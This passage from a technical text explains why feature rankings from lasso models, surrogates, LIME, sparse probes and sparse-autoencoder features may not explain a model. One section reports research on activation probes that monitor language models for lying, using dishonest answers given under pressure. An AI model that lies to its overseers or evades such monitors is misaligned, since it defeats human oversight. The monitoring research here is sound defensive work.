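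Much of the agreement on answers arose because both models tended to be right. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues found an r² of 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 among questions whose true answer was yes and 0.35 among those whose true answer was no. A lasso and boosted trees are likely to agree for the same reason, since both are fitted to the same outcomes. The lasso's ranking can help in choosing which features to test in the trees, but it is not evidence that the trees use them.

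### Choosing the target's inputs with a lasso

Suppose the hospital runs the lasso first and then trains the trees on only the twelve features the lasso keeps. The trees then cannot functionally rely on the other 288 features, because they never receive them.

This limits which features the trees can use but doesn't show how they use them. The trees may ignore some of the twelve, rank them differently or combine them in ways that a weighted sum can't express. Their predictions may also remain statistically related to a deleted feature, as with the protected attribute in the suppressor example.

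The lasso can also remove features that would have improved the trees' predictions. In the earlier example of two coins, it would remove both before the trees could learn the combination. When two blood tests give nearly identical results, the trees get whichever one the lasso kept, so another sample of patients could produce trees that use the other test.

An analyst who tests the trees by cross-validation also has to rerun the lasso on each set of training records. Otherwise, information leaks from the test records, as it did in the civil war studies.

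### Fitting a surrogate to the target's outputs

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a target model. The analyst runs the target on a set of records, replaces the recorded outcomes with the target's predictions, and fits a lasso or another simple model to those predictions. Fidelity measures how closely the two models' outputs match:

fidelity R² = 1 − (average squared difference between the outputs) / (variance of the target's output)

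A global surrogate is meant to match the target model on all records, and a local one only near a particular case. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's simplicity, its fidelity and the range of cases it covers. It is easier for a surrogate to be both simple and faithful to the target when it covers fewer cases.

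A surrogate is evidence about the target, unlike a lasso fitted to outcomes. It also avoids much of the instability described earlier, because the target's outputs contain no random noise. Suppose the target uses only the first of two blood tests that correlate at 0.95. The lasso shrinks that test's coefficient by λ, which leaves a covariance of only 0.95λ between the second test and the residual. A test needs a covariance above λ to enter the surrogate, so the second test stays out whichever patients are in the sample.

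Tan and colleagues tested this kind of case with a known formula for the risk that someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The formula gives three yes/no features weights of 3, 1 and 1. Their surrogate, given 40 features, recovered exactly those weights and assigned zero to the rest.

A surrogate describes the target model, including its mistakes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it with a fidelity of 0.92. The surrogate explained 67% of the variation in actual costs, whereas a linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%. If the network had predicted the correct average cost for every kind of customer, the two linear models would have been the same apart from sampling error, so the gap probably reflects errors in the network. The surrogate has to copy those errors to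 describe the network accurately, which makes it less suitable for learning about insurance costs.

### LIME

The best-known local surrogate is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced to explain single predictions. For a model that classifies product reviews, it works as follows:

1. Represent the review by which words are present.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting random words.
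3. Run the target model on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original review and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Use the lasso to select K words, such as ten, then refit their coefficients by weighted least squares without the lasso penalty.

The result is a list of K words, each with a positive or negative weight. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no sparse linear model that fits well if the trained model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it with the explanation.

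"Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to classify any review. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words that these models used. This score doesn't penalise an explanation for listing unused words, so it shows that LIME rarely missed a word the models used, but not that the models used every word it listed.

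They also trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. Afterwards, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. This suggests that a local surrogate can help people spot a gross error.

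Haufe and colleagues object that Ribeiro and colleagues never define which features LIME should highlight, so importance ends up meaning whatever LIME highlights. The test on product reviews does define these features, as the words in the model's formula or decision path. But that definition can't be applied directly to a model whose workings are unknown, which is when people most need LIME.

### High fidelity with a missing feature

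Suppose a target model computes

output = x₃ + 0.3 × x₁ × x₂

where each input is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. An analyst fits a linear surrogate by least squares. Because the inputs are independent, each coefficient is just that input's covariance with the output. For x₃ the covariance is 1. For x₁ it is 0.3 times the average of x₂, which is zero, and x₂ gets zero for the same reason. The best linear surrogate is therefore x₃ alone. The output has a variance of 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, so the surrogate's fidelity is 1/1.09, or about 0.92.

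The surrogate scores x₁ and x₂ at zero, but flipping x₁ always changes the target model's output by 0.6. Whether the output rises or falls depends on x₂, so the changes cancel in the average. Neither more data nor a different λ would help.

The omission can matter a great deal for decisions. Suppose a hospital flags patients whose output is above 1. For patients with x₃ = 1, who are half of the total, the output is 1.3 if x₁ and x₂ match and 0.7 if they don't. Flipping x₁ therefore changes whether the hospital flags them, yet the surrogate gives all of these patients the same output.

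Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove a general version of this result. If the inputs are independent, the best additive surrogate, which sums a separate effect for each feature, fails to capture exactly the variance that comes from interactions. This holds even if each feature's effect can be a curve of any shape, so replacing the lasso with a more flexible additive model would not reveal x₁.

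High fidelity does limit how much a missing feature can matter, provided the inputs are independent. Suppose an input is "yes" in a share q of the records. If the surrogate leaves it out, the typical (root-mean-square) effect of switching it is at most

√((1 − R²) / (q(1 − q))) standard deviations of the target's output

because a surrogate without the input cannot reproduce the variation that the input causes. In the example, this limit is 0.6 in the output's own units, exactly the effect of x₁. With a fidelity of 0.99, the limit is 0.2 standard deviations for an evenly split input, but a full standard deviation for one that is "yes" in 1% of the records. A global surrogate can therefore have nearly perfect fidelity and still omit a rare feature with a large effect.

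A local surrogate can detect the model's reliance on x₁. Suppose LIME explains a patient whose three inputs are all 1 and, after weighting by closeness, each input is independently flipped in 10% of the copies. The coefficient on x₁ is then 0.24, close to the correct local value of 0.3 per unit. If the copies all had equal weight and each input were flipped in half of them, the coefficient would be zero again, so the result depends on σ.

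To rank features across many patients, the analyst also has to combine the absolute values of the local coefficients, as Ribeiro and colleagues do. The coefficient on x₁ is positive for half of the patients and negative for the other half, so the average of the signed coefficients would be zero.

### A stand-in for the feature the target uses

Now suppose the target's output is u, a standardised blood test result. The analyst's data don't include u, but they include v, another standardised test result that has a correlation of 0.98 with u. The best linear surrogate is 0.98 × v, with a fidelity of 0.98², or about 0.96. The fidelity is higher than in the previous example, but the surrogate uses the wrong feature, since changing v alone would not affect the target's output. The limit on the effect of a missing feature doesn't apply here because u and v are not independent.

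When the target model reads raw text and the surrogate uses a list of measured features, there is a particular risk that those features are stand-ins for what the target relies on. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fitted random forests to a language model's essay scores. Fidelity on held-out essays was between 0.81 and 0.95. This is good evidence that the measured features can reproduce most of the variation in scores, but the language model might still be responding to other properties of the text that correlate with them.

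Tan and colleagues ran into the problem with COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Their surrogate gave African American defendants higher risks, and white defendants lower risks, than a model fitted to actual reoffending did. The surrogate can't show whether COMPAS uses race or uses other features that are correlated with race and missing from the data.

They therefore devised a test for missing features. If the score uses a feature that is missing from the data and also predicts reoffending, the surrogate and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The test indicated that the COMPAS data probably lack at least one important feature. In the example of u and v, there would be less signal to detect, because only 4% of the variance of u is missing from v.

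### Which checks repair which failure

A surrogate is only meant to approximate its target, so it is unfair to criticise it for leaving something out if the analyst wants a short formula that usually gives about the same output. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 does that. But fidelity measures the match between outputs, while a claim that the target ignores x₁ or uses v is about what would happen if someone changed those features, so that claim needs other checks.

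| Problem | Adding interactions to the surrogate | Querying the target with altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The target combines x₁ and x₂ | repairs it if the surrogate includes their product | shows that x₁ and x₂ matter |
| The surrogate uses v in place of u | doesn't help | shows that v has no effect, but can't identify u unless the analyst can alter it |
| The surrogate omits a rare feature | doesn't help by itself | shows the effect if the analyst tests that feature |

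In the example, adding the product x₁ × x₂ raises the fidelity from 0.92 to 1, although a lasso would still remove the product if λ were 0.3 or more. With 300 features there are 44,850 possible pairs, so the surrogate may become hard to read. Pairs alone also can't represent a combination of three features.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on language and image models. They masked random parts of an input, recorded the model's output and fitted surrogates to the results. The lasso's fidelity levelled off as they added more masked copies. A method that fits boosted trees and then extracts the most important interactions had about 15% to 25% higher fidelity on average. Removing the features this method identified as influential also changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those the lasso identified, so the lasso had missed features that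 mattered.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) uses queries to separate a feature's own effect from its effect in combination with others. In one example, a patient's x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1. Replacing this patient's x₁ with the values of randomly chosen patients lowers the output by 0.3 on average. Giving those other patients an x₁ of 1 leaves their average output unchanged. The difference between these two effects, 0.3, is the interaction effect. The method recovered interactions exactly when applied to known formulas. On models trained on data from such formulas, it was slightly less accurate than specialised methods at finding which pairs interact.

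Queries also have a weakness when features are correlated. Altering one feature can create a patient who could hardly exist, and the target's output for such a patient may reveal little about its behaviour in practice. Selbæk and Hammer built surrogates by averaging the target's outputs over altered inputs. With features correlated at 0.85, these surrogates had a fidelity of about 0.9 for tree models but only 0.54 for a neural network. They suspect that the network gives extreme outputs for unrealistic combinations of feature values, though they didn't test this directly.

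Fidelity can also vary between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found fidelity gaps of up to 13.5% for global surrogates. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, some researchers calculate fidelity separately for each outcome class when one is rare. This is sensible for the hospital, because a surrogate could match the trees on the many low-risk patients but not on the few at high risk.

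### Tests on models with known workings

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested how often explanations are unfaithful, using models made of explicit rules, whose explanations can be checked. If an explanation is faithful, everyone who matches it should get the same positive prediction. Explanations taken from the rules always passed this test, while LIME's had false positive rates of 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% on three credit and loan datasets. The test may be too strict for LIME, which is only meant to describe the model near one case, but readers could easily apply an explanation more widely.

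Selbæk and Hammer measured how well they could rebuild a model's predictions by adding up the effects in an explanation. Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, the average fidelity of these reconstructions was 0.54 for LIME and 0.80 for SHAP. Rescaling each feature's effect raised LIME's average to 0.76. Much of LIME's shortfall therefore came from wrongly scaled effects, which Selbæk and Hammer attribute to a ridge penalty in LIME's software.

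In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained 32 models to predict death or dependency after a stroke and planted a flaw in 24 of them. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, a large language model which could query them but not see inside them, to write a surrogate for each model and report the model's problems. Astra's surrogates had an average fidelity of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's 42-term surrogates. But Astra's were hardly sparse, with a median of 128 terms, about a fifth of them products of two features.

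One type of planted flaw lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for a group of 6% to 13% of patients, which cuts their predicted odds by 63%. Suppose the group is 10% of patients and the log-odds otherwise have a standard deviation of 1.3, roughly what the models' AUC of 0.79 implies. The flaw then accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the log-odds. A surrogate that missed the flaw could still have a fidelity of about 0.95, the average that Liu and Yang had set as their standard for faithful surrogates.

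Astra's separate reports identified the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a script written to look for these types of flaw found all 24. But Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failures described real but small steps in the model's output, and 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

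Liu and Yang also tested whether surprising patterns in the unflawed models were true of patients. Astra listed 601 relationships that a doctor would not expect, and 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features.

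## Sparse probes of neural networks

A surrogate is fitted only to a target model's inputs and outputs. If the target is a neural network whose weights are available, the analyst can also record the intermediate values it computes and rank those. Although these values are part of the target itself, ranking them does not necessarily show how the target works, because the ranking comes from familiar tools, a comparison of averages and a lasso, and has most of their problems.

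### Ranking the units inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers. A probe is a separate classifier that predicts a label, such as whether the text is in French, from the activations. Training a probe doesn't change the language model.

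A sparse probe uses only a few units. The method comes from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, who built on earlier ways of ranking neurons. The version that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) use in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* has five steps:

1. Run the language model on labelled texts and record the activations.
2. For each unit, compute the difference between its mean activation on texts with the label and on texts without it.
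3. Keep the k units with the largest absolute differences.
4. Fit a logistic model with a lasso penalty to those k units, and test it on new texts.
5. Repeat with other values of k.

The difference in means measures each neuron's marginal association with the class. A suppressor has the same mean in both classes, so filtering by difference in means removes it before the lasso is fitted, however much it would improve the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues also tried an exact search for the best set of k neurons, which could in principle find a suppressor, but to save computing time they first filtered the neurons in the same way.

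The difference also depends on each unit's scale. A unit that averages 21 on French texts and 20 on others outranks one that averages 0.5 on French texts and 0 on others, although the second is a much clearer sign of French. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* and add that, according to Kantamneni and colleagues, correcting for scale helps when k is below 32 and matters little when k is larger.

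Varying k shows how widely the network spreads a piece of information. Gurnee and colleagues were especially interested in superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting each neuron respond to several unrelated things. Suppose the phrase "social security" appears in 1% of texts. Three neurons always respond to it, but each also responds to 4% of the other texts, for unrelated reasons. Only 20% of the texts that activate the first neuron contain the phrase. The share rises to 86% among texts that activate the first two neurons and 99% among texts that activate all three. A probe would therefore do badly with k = 1 but very well with k = 3.

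Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 labels in seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they found that combinations of neurons represented many phrases. In middle layers, some single neurons seemed dedicated to a broad property of the text, such as being Python code. They say that their methods can't conclusively show that a neuron responds to only one thing.

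The choice of texts without the label matters as much as the choice of k. If an analyst looks for a "politician" neuron by comparing politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will rank highly. If the analyst compares them with other people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political may rank highly instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition makes neurons awkward to rank, so researchers often replace them with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum with few terms:

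h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here h is the list of activations for one token and b is a constant. Each d is a direction, a fixed pattern across the list, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training makes the sum close to h while keeping most of the f's at zero. There are m directions, usually many more than there are activations. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept, and they label it by reading the texts on which its f is highest.

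Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether these features make better probes. They reasoned that if an SAE separates concepts, a probe only has to pick out the right few features, which should help most when the training data are poor. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a front page or whether a person plays basketball. For each text, they took the last token's activations from Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAEs had between about 16,000 and a million features, and the probes used 16 or 128 of them.

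The researchers compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations: ridge logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They did this once with only the five ordinary methods and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test AUCs measures what an analyst would gain from having SAE probes available. Picking the method on validation data prevents anyone from choosing an SAE because it happened to do well on the test data.

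| Condition | What varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | nothing (up to 1,024 training texts) | chosen in 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | no average gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of texts had the label | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | no average gain |
| Changed texts | 8 tasks, some with translated texts | often worse than logistic regression |

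When labels were wrong or texts were changed, the validation data were a poor guide to the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

They also show how a weak baseline can create an apparent gain. When SAE probes could use every token instead of only the last, their share of wins against last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use every token.

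SAE features may still be meaningful despite these results. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the network's true units, if anyone knew them, might improve probes only slightly, because logistic regression on raw activations already works well. In one test, a single SAE feature did better than logistic regression at judging the grammar of sentences mislabelled in the dataset. But the SAE probes predicted no better on average, so good prediction can't be the reason for preferring a ranking of SAE features to another ranking.

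The top-ranked features sometimes revealed more about the dataset than about the network. One feature alone distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mostly to punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Logistic regression revealed the same flaw in the dataset. In another task, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 after they were translated into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Listing this feature as "living room" would have been accurate only for English.

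### Probes with one to ten positive examples

Developers of AI systems want to use probes to catch rare misbehaviour such as lying. They may have thousands of honest answers and only a few confirmed lies. This is the rare-event problem again, with activations as the features.

Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this situation with two tasks. Probes on Gemma-2-9B had to detect spam emails, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B had to detect dishonest answers to questions that the model had answered correctly when not pressed to lie. They trained the probes on a few positive examples and either equally few negatives or many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

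| Positive examples | Task | Gain in AUC from many negatives | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Spam | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| 1 to 10 | Honesty | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| 50 to 150 | Spam | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| 50 to 150 | Honesty | 0.007 | 0.041 |

Recall here is the share of positives that the probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives. The figures are averages for the five probes with the highest AUC, so they may not hold for weaker ones. On text-message spam, which the probes hadn't seen in training, extra negatives slightly lowered recall.

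This may seem to conflict with the finding that adding non-events hardly helps, but the starting points differ. The standard error of a difference in means, in standard deviations of the unit, is

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With three of each it is 0.82, and with three positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.58. Further negatives would then change almost nothing.

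The same formula shows why a probe may be useful even if its feature ranking is unreliable. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features with normally distributed activations, and the mean activation of one feature differs by two standard deviations between lies and honest answers. With three lies and three honest answers, about 235 unrelated features would show at least as large a difference by chance. With three lies and 1,750 honest answers, about nine would. Real SAE features are mostly zero with occasional large values, so the exact numbers would differ. A probe that adds up many features can still detect lies well because much of the noise averages out, but a developer who reads the top feature's label as "what lying looks like inside the model" would probably be wrong.

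Tyagi and Heimersheim also used another language model to write extra positive examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying them by ten or twenty made performance worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the artificial examples.

Half the examples in every test set were positive, a far higher share than a monitor would see in use. When lies are very rare, even a probe with a high AUC can raise mostly false alarms, as the earlier model with an AUC of 0.90 did. Tyagi and Heimersheim also caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and that success with it doesn't guarantee success with subtler kinds of misalignment.

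### How the ranking depends on the units

An analyst can describe the same activations using neurons, SAE features or other methods, and each choice produces a different list of features. Three papers from 2026 show how much this choice matters.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to produce a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. On the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders tested. The transcoders did better mainly at detecting particular two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 more of these phrases. The best neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988.

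They then looked at the text that activated each selected unit most strongly. This text contained the right phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoders, but almost never for neurons. When a phrase is rare, a neuron can have a high AUC even if other text activates it most strongly. If a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, an AUC of 0.988 means that about 1,200 of the other tokens activate the neuron more strongly than the phrase does. It would therefore be wrong to call it a neuron for that phrase, even though it ranks first.

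Rankings can also change when researchers train the same kind of SAE twice. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs from different random starting points on the same activations. They ranked features by how much worse the language model predicted text when each feature was set to zero (ablation). In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

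They trace this to a few enormous activations, which make one direction account for most of the variation in a layer. Suppose the signal along that direction is (1, 0). An SAE can represent it with one feature that points the same way, or with two features that point 45 degrees to either side:

(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

Both are exact, and an SAE that limits only the number of active features may learn either, or any of countless others. Deleting one of the pair removes half of the signal and leaves an unwanted sideways part of 0.5. The deletion does real damage, so the feature ranks highly, even though it exists only because of how this SAE divided up the signal.

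A lasso-style penalty on the sizes of the f's makes the choice less arbitrary. The single feature has a size of 1, while the pair have sizes of 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, so the penalty favours the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the dominant direction before training also worked. The problem was severe in five of their ten models and absent from the two Gemma models, one of which was Kantamneni and colleagues' main model.

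In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) used independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is far from bell-shaped. It finds at most as many components as the activations have dimensions, far fewer than an SAE has features. On eight datasets and three small language models, probes on these components were about as accurate as probes on SAE features, but many components had no close counterpart among the SAE features. This resembles the sets of equally good models described earlier, except that here the target model stays fixed and only the directions used to describe it change.

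### Information the network doesn't use

A more basic objection to reading a probe's ranking as an explanation is that the probe is trained to predict a label from activations, without reference to the network's output. Deleting every layer after the probed one would change neither the probe's accuracy nor its ranking. The ranking therefore shows that the label can be read from certain units, but not whether the network uses them.

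Researchers first worried about an even simpler problem, that the probe might do the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. In the control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "bank" might always be a verb and "run" always an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define

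selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at predicting parts of speech.

Low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe learned the task itself instead of extracting the answer from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although other tests had suggested that it was unusually selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain random labels. That assumption does look doubtful, because activations usually show which word the model is processing, and in a control task the word determines the label.

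Researchers now adapt control tasks to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes internal states recorded while a model reasons step by step, to predict which states will succeed when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes still beat their shuffled controls. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position. But no control task can show that the network uses the information a probe detects, because control tasks also don't take the network's output into account.

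### Removing information

To learn whether a model uses a property, an analyst has to change the activations and observe the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the predictions depended on it (*Amnesic Probing*).

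Many researchers use a quicker version that removes only the direction the probe found. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h · w)w

which leaves nothing along w. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this doesn't remove the information. Suppose a layer stores the same yes/no value y in two units, so h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second unit perfectly. What happens to the network's output depends on which unit the later layers read. If they read the first, the output goes wrong even though the information is still there. If they read the second, nothing changes, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need y.

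Jiang found the same pattern in small trained networks. In a network trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, but a refitted probe still read the depth perfectly. The remedy is the procedure Elazar and colleagues used, which fits a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing. Deleting all these directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained networks by 71% and 89%, whereas deleting as many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In every pretrained model, the layer where a variable was easiest to read came several layers after the one where deleting it did the most damage.

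The example also applies to sparse probes. Setting the top k units to zero leaves intact any copies of their information in lower-ranked units, and such copies are likely because the lasso tends to keep only one of several near-duplicates. Refitting a probe on the remaining units is an easy way to check for them. Even repeated deletion removes only what a linear probe can read, so a network might still recover the information nonlinearly.

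### Steering features

An analyst can also steer a model instead of removing information from it. Steering adds c × d to the activations at every token, where d is an SAE feature's direction and c sets the size and sign of the push. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually test a feature's label with a single push of typical size, and that other sizes and combinations can change the conclusion.

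Researchers asked three small language models questions such as "what fascinates you?", and each model's answers were full of its own characteristic vocabulary. They ranked sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by how much more active they were in those answers than in other answers. Pushing against the top feature reduced the vocabulary to between 9% and 40% of its usual rate, depending on the model. Pushing towards it in Llama-3.1-8B made the vocabulary appear in 50% to 80% of answers about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres, and most of this text was still fluent. In these cases, the ranking found a feature that affects the output.

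The labels did less well. In Qwen3-1.7B, the texts that most activated one feature were full of phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so the obvious label was "AI disclaimer". If that label is right, pushing the model towards the feature should produce more disclaimers.

| Push (c) | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

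At +500, the model instead began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that setting were free of repetitive or degraded wording, compared with 89 without steering, so some of the change may just be a result of degraded output. A feature in Gemma-2-2B gives cleaner evidence. At one setting, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, while answers in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and 88.9% of the text was intact. This kind of switch seems to be uncommon, or at least hard to detect, since a screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent case.

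Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also pushed against three Qwen features at once. In 7 of 72 answers, the recipe kept its headings and layout but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients. This happened in 6 of 2,400 answers when they pushed about equally hard in random directions, and in none of 360 when they pushed against other sets of three features. They conclude that any one of the three features can substitute for the others. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the three features differ from random directions, because three pushes together move the activations almost twice as far as one. When they pushed against the top feature alone with about the same total force, the codes appeared in 1 of 90 answers.

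### What a successful intervention supports

If a unit ranks highly and changing it changes the output as its label predicts, that is good evidence that the network's output depends on the unit, at least for the prompts and sizes of change tested. The soup recipes in Llama's characteristic vocabulary are an example. A developer could reasonably use such a feature to control the model's style.

The intervention doesn't confirm the rest of the list. The probe ranks units by how well they separate two sets of texts, and the fifth unit may affect the output more than the first. To rank units by their effects, the analyst has to change each by a comparable amount. Liu and Han did something close to this with independent components and SAE features. They deleted the features most associated with one class of news article and measured how selectively this disrupted a probe for that class. The disruption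 was more selective with components when they deleted few features, but this difference disappeared as they deleted more. They measured the effect on probes, not on what the language model wrote.

Steering can also show what a network could do with a feature rather than what it normally does. In Qwen, a push of 500 is about a third of the typical length of the activation vector, and it applies to every token, including tokens where the feature is normally inactive. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues, who found that an intervention can produce the expected output through a normally dormant pathway. Replacing the feature's value with one recorded from another real text is a more natural test, although it can still create combinations of values that never occur together.

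An intervention that has no effect supports an even weaker conclusion, because another unit may carry the same information or compensate for the change. Almost any large enough push will damage the output, so damage from a large push may not show that the model relies on the feature. Random pushes as large as the ones used in Qwen cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, and the standard checks for broken text often missed comparable damage. Analysts therefore need to compare the effect of pushing along each feature with the effect of equally large pushes in random directions, and to read the outputs as well as count them.

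## When a ranking counts as an explanation

If an analyst ranks a model's features by how much changing each one alters the output, and compares the results with random changes, the ranking is about the right model and measures a real effect. It may still not explain what the model does, because an explanation has to answer someone's question, and only a few questions can be answered with an ordered list of features.

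### The argument in four premises

The case for treating a ranking as an explanation goes as follows:

1. The analyst computed the ranking from the target model, the one whose behaviour needs explaining.
2. The score behind the ranking measures a kind of reliance that the analyst has named.
3. The reader's question doesn't depend on anything the ranking omits, such as the signs, sizes and shapes of the effects, interactions between features, or the intercept.
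4. The reader can use the ranking to answer the question.

Therefore, the ranking explains the target model's behaviour to that reader, for that question.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. If this definition is right, we can't tell whether a ranking is an explanation without knowing who will read it and why.

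### The right model and a named score

People often rank the features of a stand-in model and attribute the ranking to the target model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accuses the news organisation ProPublica of this mistake. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, the commercial reoffending score, and found that the linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. It concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. If the effect of age is curved, a linear model could give weight to race as a result, just as curvature gave irrelevant features weight in the simulated mortality data.

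Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This could be too strict, since a surrogate that closely matches its target may be all a reader needs. But to show what the target relies on, the analyst has to alter the target's inputs and see whether its output changes as the surrogate implies. If it does, the evidence for the explanation comes from the target, and the surrogate was just a way of finding it.

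Even when the ranking comes from the right model, a score can be hard to interpret. Haufe and colleagues argue that even a simple, sparse model can't be interpreted unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose, because a feature may have a nonzero weight only because it cancels noise in other features. Such a feature is called a suppressor. In a hiring model, a nonzero weight on sex could mean that the model uses sex as a sign of how well someone will work, or that it uses sex to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another feature.

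Stating which kind of reliance is meant answers part of this objection. An applicant may only want to know whether changing the recorded sex alone would change the score, and the answer doesn't depend on which role sex plays. But someone who asks *why* the model gives weight to sex needs to know about the data.

### Reading a linear model

Rudin mainly argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read, so that nobody needs a separate explanation. If an explanation were completely faithful to a model, she argues, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. The coefficients and intercept of a linear model meet this standard, because anyone who has them can calculate every prediction from the inputs.

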